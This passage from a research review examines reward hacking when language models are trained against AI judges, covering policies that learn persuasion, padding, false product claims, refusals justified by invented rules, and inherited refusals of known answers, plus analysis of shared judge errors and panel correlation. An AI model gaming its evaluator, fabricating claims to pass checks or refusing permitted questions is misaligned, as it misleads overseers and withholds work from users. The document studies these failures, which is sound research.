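The exploits fall into persuasion, padding and degenerate output, which abandons the task or fills the answer with irrelevant features.

| Training run | What the policy learned | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Convincing arguments for wrong answers | Persuasion, in a flawed experiment |
| Liang and colleagues | False claims about products | Persuasion |
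| Liu and colleagues, reasoning judge | Refusals with an invented justification | Persuasion and degenerate output |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Longer and partly complete answers | Mostly padding |
| Wang and colleagues | Planted words, formats and blessings | Degenerate output |
| Wang and colleagues, self-praise | Praise for its own answer | Persuasion, with a planted reward |
| *OPD Before RL* | Unsupported claims of correctness | Persuasion |

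The shopping assistant and the invented rules are the clearest cases of manipulation, because in both the policy made a false claim that changed the verdict. The shopping assistant's users couldn't check the product's features, so giving a judge more information would help there. More information might not have been enough for the gold judge, which had the user's request and still accepted the claim that a rule forbade an ordinary essay.

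Unsupported claims of correctness are a milder form of manipulation. They put some pressure on the judge but offer no evidence, and a judge can learn to ignore them. Most of the false statements in the medical answers don't count as manipulation by the definitions used here, since nothing suggests that the policy added them to make a weak answer look better supported.

These studies don't show what percentage of the behaviour policies learn from a favourable verdict is manipulative. None of them counted fabrications per answer before and after training, as Wei and colleagues did for the Old Bailey prosecutors. The most detailed count, by Mahmoud and colleagues, points towards padding and overlooked omissions, but its method would have missed much of the persuasion. Manipulation seems to be a real but smaller part of what policies learn, at least when the judge is weak enough to reward something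 easier.

Stronger judges may change that balance. A judge that detects missing points and doesn't reward empty praise leaves fewer easy exploits, so those that remain are more likely to involve a false claim that the judge accepts. The two main studies of judge strength are consistent with this idea but don't establish it. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge was gpt-oss-120b, the same model that Liu and colleagues' policy fooled with invented rules. That exploit took at least 700 steps to emerge, and Mahmoud and colleagues' runs ended after about 475, although steps in the two experiments weren't the same size. The rubrics may also have protected the judge, because a refusal can't satisfy a criterion that requires a particular medical fact, though an invented fact might.

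## When the judge shares the policy's errors

The refusals that fooled Liu and colleagues' gold judge looked odd to a human reader. But a policy and its judges can also all treat the same false claim as true. Answers that repeat the claim then look normal, and an evaluation with a similar judge passes them.

### How a shared error survives training

In an invented example, a widely copied web page says that a bridge opened in 1931, when it really opened in 1932. A policy and two judges all learned from copies of that page.

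1. The policy answers a question about the bridge eight times. It has seen both dates, and it writes 1931 five times and 1932 three times.
2. The judge has no answer key and treats 1931 as the right date, so it accepts the five wrong answers and rejects the three right ones.
3. With rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of about 0.77 and each right answer about −1.29. Over many updates, the policy stops writing 1932.
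4. The developer evaluates the policy with the other judge, which also accepts 1931. Measured accuracy on this question has risen from 62.5% to 100%, while true accuracy has fallen from 37.5% to zero.

If the policy had written 1931 all eight times, the equal scores would have left it unchanged. A shared error therefore does the most damage when the policy's answers still vary, since training merely fails to correct an error the policy already makes every time.

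The policy gives the wrong date by mistake, so this loop doesn't require manipulation, but it can make manipulation easier. Zahraei and colleagues found that judges give high scores to bare assertions they already treat as true, and a judge that already treats 1931 as correct may be less likely to question an invented source for it.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Seeing the proposed answer might have swayed them, so Jin and colleagues also had them solve the questions again without it. In 79.0% of cases, they repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it. When the models used their own verdicts as feedback over five rounds, they corrected only 1.5–5.9% of their initially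 wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

Nobody trained the models in that experiment, so it shows errors persisting but not spreading. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also became more likely to accept the wrong answers. Accuracy was low because Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first. When it could reason, it was right about 84% of the time, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only about 9 points after training.

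A judge can share a policy's errors because they are the same model, both were trained from the same earlier model, or one was trained on the other's outputs. Models with no such connection can also make the same mistakes.

### The same model

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is an early study of self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs too highly. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose between their own summary and one by another model or a person, without labels showing who wrote which. The models tended to choose their own. The study had no human ratings of which summaries were better, but when two models each prefer their own summary to the other's, at least one of them is wrong.

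GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time, and models that recognised their own text better also preferred it more strongly. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that the correlation doesn't prove it. The models are also old, and Llama 2's preferences were unreliable because it reversed its choice 89% of the time when the two summaries swapped places.

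A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated this justified preference from bias and found that much of the self-preference in capable models was justified. But when strong models were wrong, they were more biased towards their own answer than weaker models were. Having the judge reason at length before giving its verdict reduced this bias.

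A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so Jin and colleagues looked only at wrong answers. Each of their six models judged errors made by all six, without knowing which model had made them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, the researchers found that the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. For example, a judge that accepts half of another model's errors would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

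Better models don't necessarily check themselves better. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured what they call verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of the answers that pass a check are right, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or by models in the same family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. A developer who upgrades the policy and the judge to the same new model may therefore have a judge that misses more of the policy's remaining errors.

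Part of the reason may be that newer models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues found signs of this in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% for older Llama and Qwen models. If a model misses an error in its own check, it is likely to miss it again as the judge. Checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles. It helped less with factual questions, because a judge needs much the same knowledge to check a fact as to supply it.

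### A common ancestor

Two different models may share most of their parameters or training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Llama 3.1 70B and a Llama 3.2 model that adds image processing to it did so in 97% of those cases. Across hundreds of models, pairs agreed on wrong answers more often when they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size.

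A judge from the same model family as the policy isn't always more lenient towards it. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large Gemma and Llama judges rated smaller models from their own families 3.8% and 2.6% more favourably than the other judges did, while a large Qwen judge rated a model from its own family 2.8% less favourably. Developers therefore can't tell how biased a judge will be just from knowing that it shares the policy's model family.

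### Training on the judge's outputs

Developers often train a new model on text written by a stronger one, then use the stronger model or a related one as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this gives the new model an unfair advantage. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against each other on two benchmarks.

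For each student in a pair, Li and colleagues calculated

(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers,

and the preference leakage score is the average for the two students. If each teacher prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons, each student's average win rate is 50% and the score is 20%. Because both teachers judge the same answers, a student that is simply better doesn't raise the score.

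The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both groups of students. A preference that both teachers share cancels out of the score, so a score near zero doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama were fair judges.

Li and colleagues also varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. The scores below are for Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families.

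| Link between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, closely related version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

A judge's preferences can thus pass through one student to another with little loss. A developer who buys or downloads training data may not know which model wrote it, so they can't always tell whether the judge is independent.

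RLAIF usually trains on a judge's verdicts rather than its text. Li and colleagues tested a setup closer to this using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on choices between pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They trained the students on human-written examples, then on choices made by GPT-4o or Gemini. The score fell to 5.2%, so training on a judge's text seems to transfer much more of its preferences than training on its choices, at least after a short run.

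Recognition doesn't seem to explain the effect, because judges who saw one answer at a time identified their students' work with only 41–53% accuracy. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so their answers carried recognisable traces of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove the traces of style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. This suggests the judges were responding partly to style, which is also what a policy can most easily learn to imitate.

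### Unrelated models that make the same mistakes

Choosing a judge from another developer removes these direct links, but the two models may still resemble each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of this similarity called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, whether or not it is right. Chance agreement allows for the fact that accurate models will often agree just because both are right. With *k* options and average probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ on the correct one, it is

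*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*k* − 1).

If two models each put 80% on the correct one of four options, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they agree 80% of the time, κ is about 0.42, which means they tend to go wrong on the same questions and in the same way.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Each judge marked more answers as right when they came from models similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since accurate models resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

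In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A leaderboard based on this judge would have ranked the weaker model higher.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after the correction for chance. They warned that this could undermine juries of AI judges. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The study also can't show that similarity causes lenient judging, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing the model's abilities.

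*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74–0.82, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. These figures probably overstate the problem because error is measured as the forecast minus the outcome, so when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a clearer example of a shared mistake. Four models calculated that a particle would make 2,500 revolutions in an accelerator, instead of the correct 3,536, because they all made the same assumption when setting up the problem.

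### How one doubt removed a whole category

These studies mostly measure what judges accept, not what a policy learns from them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tracked judges' errors across 814 training runs. They used GRPO to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

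The judges were five open models about the same size as the policies. Each saw only the question and the answer, and gave a probability that the answer was right. At the usual threshold of 0.5, one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70–80% of answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore also tested stricter thresholds. At the strictest, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

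One set of 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, and the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12. It rejected "Rome" even though it gave that answer a 96% chance of being right, because the threshold was about 98%.

After 120 training steps, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it could name before training, including those of the Ottoman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam. None of the 187 had appeared in training. Llama still answered almost every question about present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. Training had made Llama refuse most of these questions but left its knowledge mostly intact.

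A strict grader makes a policy refuse more questions of every kind. To separate this effect from that of the judge's particular errors, Yue and Vance trained other policies with an answer key but marked right answers wrong at random, often enough to produce the same overall refusal rate. Llama trained this way refused about half of the questions about capitals of former states. Strictness therefore explains part of the loss, but not why it fell so heavily on one category.

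To prove the cause, they replaced the judge with hand-edited verdicts. They copied the rejections of another strict judge, Mistral-Nemo, onto the training questions and changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers about former states.

| Former-state answers rejected in training | Capitals Llama refused | Capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
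| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

They repeated the test with Llama and a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key would. When the grader rejected all 12 answers instead of none, refusals on questions about former-state capitals rose from 5% to 90%. A few verdicts among 750 questions were therefore enough to determine whether the model mostly answered or mostly refused questions in that category.

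The policies also went further than their judges. At the strictest threshold, the judge OLMo-2 turned down 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right and 46% of the present-day ones, a gap of 38 percentage points. The policy trained against it refused 89% and 5%, a gap of 84 points.

### Why the usual checks missed it

The loss didn't show up in accuracy or the overall refusal rate. The judges changed which questions the policies refused, but not how many. At the strictest threshold, policies trained against the judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that refused equally often after random rejections.

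With the Qwen and Mistral judges at the lenient threshold, Llama refused to name 42% and 38%, respectively, of the former-state capitals it had known, though individual runs ranged from 10% to 68%. The training would still have looked like a success, because Llama's overall score was about the same as at the usual threshold and it gave a third as many wrong answers. A developer would have noticed the problem only by counting refusals separately for each kind of question.

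A panel didn't solve the problem either. Yue and Vance trained policies on the majority verdict of all five judges, set to accept 35% of answers. The panel told right answers from wrong ones better than any of its members, but it still rejected 11 of the 12 former-state answers from Qwen and 10 of the 12 from Llama. The judges mostly rejected the same answers, even though they came from different developers. After training, the Qwen policy refused 85% of the capitals and the Llama policy refused 95%.

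The strict threshold was part of the cause. A more lenient majority would have rejected only two of Qwen's 12 answers and four of Llama's. Single judges that rejected two or fewer removed at most 12% of the category, so a looser panel might have preserved much more of it, but the researchers didn't train with one. Policies trained with a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, refused none of the capitals they had known. The Qwen judge also did no damage at its usual threshold when it was given the reference answer.

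As with the capitals, policies trained against the strict judges stopped answering many questions of the form "In what country is X?". After this training, Llama refused 83% of new questions that it had answered correctly almost every time before, compared with 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

These results show inherited bias, not persuasion. The policies wrote at most 32 tokens and gave no explanations, so they had little room to argue. The judges erred by rejecting right answers, whereas a manipulative policy benefits when a judge accepts wrong ones. Yue and Vance also didn't show that the effect occurs in longer, open-ended answers.

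### Errors that did not spread

The same experiments suggest that shared errors do limited damage. When a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy often memorised it for that question but learned little that affected other questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

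The form of an answer spread much more easily. When Yue and Vance rewarded long wrong answers, the policies in all eight runs wrote longer answers to new questions. A confident tone and a habit of citing sources are also matters of form, and a policy can use them on any question. The experiment didn't test either, but its result gives some reason to expect persuasive habits to spread further than individual false claims.

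Policies gained surprisingly little knowledge from better-informed graders. Those trained with the answer key, with Sonnet, or with a judge that saw the reference answer corrected only about one more answer per 100 new questions than those trained without outside knowledge.

Those other policies were graded against their own earlier answers. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question. If at least 20 of them agreed, that answer became the key, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. On new questions, these policies scored on average 0.2 points out of 100 below those trained with the real answer key. They also refused to give only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the capitals of former states that they had known.

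This method works because a model's consistency is a fairly good sign that it is right, and because the vote doesn't add another model's uncertainty. The researchers also fixed the answer key before training, so the policy couldn't change it. But the method rewards any error that the policy makes consistently. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) raises the same concern about policies that supply their own rewards, and proposes pooling answers from several policies so that the reward depends less on any one of them.

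The weakness appeared when Qwen trained on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. When 20 to 25 of its 32 samples agreed on an answer, that answer was right 47% of the time. The vote still rewarded these answers, and the policy learned to answer nearly every question. It gave 28 wrong answers per 100 questions and scored 3.4 points below the policy trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 samples to agree removed the gap, but a developer needs some questions with known answers to find the right threshold.

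## Why several judges help only where their errors differ

### The case for panels

A developer worried about one judge's weaknesses can combine the verdicts of several. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for doing so. The researchers, at the AI company Cohere, compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer, and the panel went with the majority. The table shows how well the judges' verdicts agreed with those of human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa.

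| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Panel of three | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The panel also ranked chat models more like human voters did, and cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4. On one set of questions, models' scores were most inflated when they judged themselves. Averaging the judges' scores weakens a bias like this because the other two judges don't share it.

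Much of the advantage over GPT-4 came from the choice of judges, though. On Natural Questions, each panel member alone beat GPT-4, and Haiku alone nearly matched the panel on all three datasets. GPT-4's result also depended on its instructions. When Verga and colleagues told it not to "overthink", its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The judges also had reference answers, and nobody trained a policy against the panel.

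### What averaging removes

Suppose *J* judges score an answer, and each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. The errors average zero, each has variance σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. The panel's average error is the sum of the *J* errors divided by *J*. The variance of that sum contains *J* variances of σ² and *J*(*J* − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

variance of the average error = [*J*σ² + *J*(*J* − 1)ρσ²] / *J*² = σ²(1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*).

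Adding judges shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second term grows towards ρσ². The variance is σ²/*J* if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but it stays at σ² however many judges there are if the errors are identical (ρ = 1).

The effective number of judges is how many independent judges would give an equally reliable average. Setting σ² divided by this number equal to the variance above gives

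effective number = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.5, four judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent judges, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. No panel with that correlation can be equivalent to more than 1/ρ = 2 independent judges.

This limits how far a developer can trust a high score. If half of a high score from one judge reflects quality, averaging four independent judges would raise that share to 80%. If the judges' errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, averaging four would raise it to only 62%, and adding more judges could not raise it above 67%.

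### Picking the best of many answers

Choosing high-scoring answers also selects for the judges' errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how this affects a panel in a simple case. The policy writes *K* answers, and the one with the highest average score wins. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the panel overrates the winner on average by at most

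√(2*v* log *K*),

where *v* is the variance of the panel's average error. (This leaves out any constant amount by which the judges overrate all answers to a prompt, since it can't change which one wins.) With 32 answers and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 2.63σ for one judge and 2.08σ for four. It never falls below 1.86σ, however large the panel.

Choosing from more answers can cancel the benefit of adding judges. When an infinitely large panel with ρ = 0.5 chooses from 1,024 answers, the overstatement has the same limit, 2.63σ, as when one judge chooses from 32. The actual overstatement is usually smaller, because the winning answer also needs to be fairly good. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit.

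The errors that remain after averaging are mostly shared. At ρ = 0.5, we can split each judge's error into a part common to all judges and a part of its own, each with variance 0.5σ². Averaging four judges leaves the common part unchanged and cuts the variance of the individual parts to 0.125σ². The common part is then 80% of the remaining variance, up from 50% with one judge. So if a bad answer wins with four judges, most of them probably scored it too high.

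Afrin and Shihab extend the limit to a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same assumptions after the search has adapted to them. Policy training may not meet this condition, because once a policy has learned a habit that the judges overrate, the judges' errors on its answers no longer average zero.

They also ran a small test with real judges. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. On the 120 problems reserved for testing, choosing answers by the average of all five scores gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing by one judge's score (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Overstatement fell by 0.107 on the judges' common scale (0.080 to 0.139).

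The panel helped only slightly. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the 120 problems, and the panel picked a correct answer for 12. The best single judge, chosen beforehand on other problems, did so for nine, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly picked better answers than the plain average. The test involved no training and covered only one task and one very weak model, whose answers were correct only 3% of the time.

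In a separate test with more varied prompts, four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Going from one judge to four reduced the overstatement in scores by 33% and 46% for the two models that wrote the answers, but reduced the loss from missing the best available answer by only 10% and 16%. So a panel may do more to correct inflated scores than to find better answers.

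### When every judge accepts

The effect of shared errors is easier to see when judges only accept or reject answers. If three judges each accept a certain kind of wrong answer 60% of the time and their errors are independent, all three accept it 22% of the time (0.6³), compared with 60% if the same answers fool all of them. A majority vote doesn't help with this kind of answer even when the errors are independent, because voting only reduces errors that each judge makes less than half the time. At least two of the three judges accept it 65% of the time, more often than a single judge does.

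Real panels fall between these extremes. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) changed numbers in true statements from a fact-checking dataset, then asked small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models whether the results were true. They left out false statements that GPT-4o couldn't recognise as false, to avoid impossibly hard cases. The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the remaining false statements, about three times the 5.1% expected from their individual error rates if their errors were independent. When the researchers changed names instead of numbers, the judges unanimously accepted only 3.1%, but this was 18 times the expected rate.

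Larger judges didn't solve the problem. On 190 false scientific claims, a panel of larger models from the same three families made about as many mistakes by majority vote as the panel of smaller models (44 compared with 40), but it was unanimously wrong more often (21 times compared with 10).

A developer might call for a more careful check only when the judges disagree. This saves money, but it passes every answer that fools all the judges. In Zhou and Lin's tests with changed numbers, 20% of the false statements were accepted this way. Requiring unanimous acceptance gave the same 20%, compared with 43% under a majority vote, but it also reduced the share of true statements accepted from 58% to 27%. When the same judges could see a trusted reference, they didn't unanimously accept any of the false statements.

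### Why agreement can't prove an answer right

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores can detect shared errors without outside information or an assumption about how the errors arise.

In a hypothetical example, every judge gives answer A an 8 and answer B a 4. The judges may be right. Or A may deserve a 4 and B an 8, with every judge overrating A because it cites an invented study and underrating B because it admits uncertainty. In both cases, the errors average zero across the two answers and the scores are identical, so no calculation from the scores can distinguish the cases.

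The general proof follows the same idea. Let *q* be an answer's true quality and *e*ⱼ the error of judge *j*, so that its score is *q* + *e*ⱼ. Take any quantity *h* that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Now suppose that the true quality is really *q* + *h* and that each judge's error is really *e*ⱼ − *h*. The scores don't change, because

(*q* + *h*) + (*e*ⱼ − *h*) = *q* + *e*ⱼ.

But the panel's average error has changed by *h*, which can be arbitrarily large. Anything a developer might calculate from the scores, such as the judges' agreement or the correlation between their scores, is the same in both cases.

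Disagreement can even point the wrong way. Under the assumptions used above, the expected squared distance between a judge's score and the panel's average is

σ²(1 − ρ)(*J* − 1)/*J*.

Suppose four judges' errors each have variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the expected mean squared deviation of the judges' scores from the panel average falls from 0.75σ² to zero, while the variance of the panel's average error rises from 0.25σ² to σ². The panel therefore looks most reliable at ρ = 1, where averaging does not reduce its errors.

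Developers therefore need a reference measure to find a shared error, and an inaccurate one can mislead them. Random mistakes in the reference look like errors that all the judges share, because every judge differs from the reference on the same answers. Suppose four judges have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the reference has an error variance of 0.5. The judges' errors will then appear to have a correlation of 0.33, and the panel will seem to be worth two independent judges instead of four. If the reference instead makes the same mistakes as the judges, comparing them won't reveal those mistakes, as happened with the gold judge that Liu and colleagues' policy fooled.

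Two references with unrelated errors would solve the problem of random mistakes, because their errors cancel when a developer compares the judges with both. Such references are hard to get, as Afrin and Shihab found when they tried two reward models from different families. The models' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model ranked answers poorly on the open-ended prompts, where developers most need AI judges.

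### How many judges a panel is worth

Where human labels are available, researchers can measure how strongly judges' errors correlate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the tasks, MNLI and SNLI, judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose the more plausible of two explanations. The right answer in these three tasks is the one that most of 100 people chose. In RewardBench, judges choose the better of two responses to a prompt. The final column shows Kohli's estimate of how accurate the panel would be if each judge kept its error rate but the errors were independent.

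| Task | Effective number of judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. The first five judges were already equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similar judges could not raise the number above about 2.6. All nine gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

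The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on every task, but a developer needs labelled examples to identify that judge. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or estimating each judge's typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy estimated for a panel whose judges make independent errors.

Some of the correlation could come from the questions. People disagree about many of them, so the models may share a reasonable minority view. But on MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges, and RewardBench, which has clearer answers, gave the lowest figure. Hard questions also cause errors in every judge, related or not. Kohli sorted the questions into ten levels of difficulty, but 66–87% of the gap remained unexplained.

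Newer models don't seem to be more independent. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the same three sets of sentence tasks to test 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. By Kohli's formula, the 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent judges, slightly less than Kohli's nine judges were worth on each task. This implies average correlations between judges of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's panel. The newer panel included up to five models from one developer, which may explain part of the increase.

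How much a panel helps depends partly on what a developer wants from it. Li, Yu and Li also measured how closely the judges' votes matched the full spread of human answers, and found that the panel did as well as between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly chosen people. They estimate that doubling it to 64 similar models would add the equivalent of at most about 0.12 of a person.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers many more models, but it measures how they answer questions, not how they judge answers. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

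All these tasks have short answers from a fixed list. Judges' errors could be less correlated on long, open-ended answers, which leave more room for different mistakes. But a policy that writes long answers also has more chances to find a mistake that the judges share.

### Prompts and repeated sampling

The simplest way to form a panel is to ask one model several times. This removes some random variation in the model's verdicts but leaves its tendencies and gaps in knowledge unchanged. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model 300 claims, each with a fixed set of evidence. The model was right about 186 of them. When they asked it five times, shuffled the evidence each time and took the majority verdict, it was right about 196.

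Giving judges different prompts adds little more. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to check labels for e-commerce data, combined models and prompts into 21 judges that were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding another prompt helped less than adding another family. The panel still outperformed each of its members, unlike most of Kohli's panels.

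Reordering the options can change a judge's verdict without making it much more independent of the other judges' verdicts. Li, Yu and Li reordered the options for one judge at a time and replaced its original answers with its new ones. In 86 of 91 comparisons, the new answers resembled the other judges' answers more closely than if the judge had changed the same number of answers at random.

Kohli tried rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the sampling more random, applying each change to all nine judges at once. The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Reasoning can make a judge better at spotting an error, but it may also lead several judges to the same wrong conclusion.

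### Developers, size and training data

Using judges from different developers helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's MNLI test, the correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.44 when they came from the same developer and 0.39 when they came from different ones. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.93 independent judges. *SynthAVE* found a larger gap between same-family and cross-family pairs, perhaps because many of its same-family pairs were one model with two prompts.

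More accurate models share more mistakes, as Goel and colleagues also found, and accuracy can matter more than who built the models. On the leaderboard with 71 models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* estimates that two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the increase was about 13.5 points. On the larger leaderboard of open models, origin mattered more. Sharing a company added 6.6 points, sharing a base architecture added 7.6, and higher accuracy added about 5.

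Models of different sizes can differ more in which claims they get wrong than models from different companies. Pavlíček and colleagues measured how closely pairs of judges matched in which claims they got right and wrong, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A large Qwen model and a large Gemma model scored 0.78, while the large and small Qwen models scored 0.52. Both large models were reluctant to reach a verdict. For example, one claim named two men imprisoned for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the evidence described the sentence without naming them. The large models answered that there wasn't enough information, while the small one accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had.

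Evidence about training data is less direct, because developers rarely publish theirs. Afrin and Shihab describe experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) in which groups of reward models held up better when their pretraining had started from different random values than when only their fine-tuning had. Even the better groups shared some weaknesses that a policy could exploit. The comparison suggests that differences introduced early in training matter more than those introduced at the end, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training data.

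### Different roles and different kinds of judge

A developer can also give each model a different job. In the procedure that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, two models quoted evidence for or against a claim. A third, the auditor, decided what each quotation showed, without knowing which side had used it. A program then worked out the verdict from the quotations that passed the audit.

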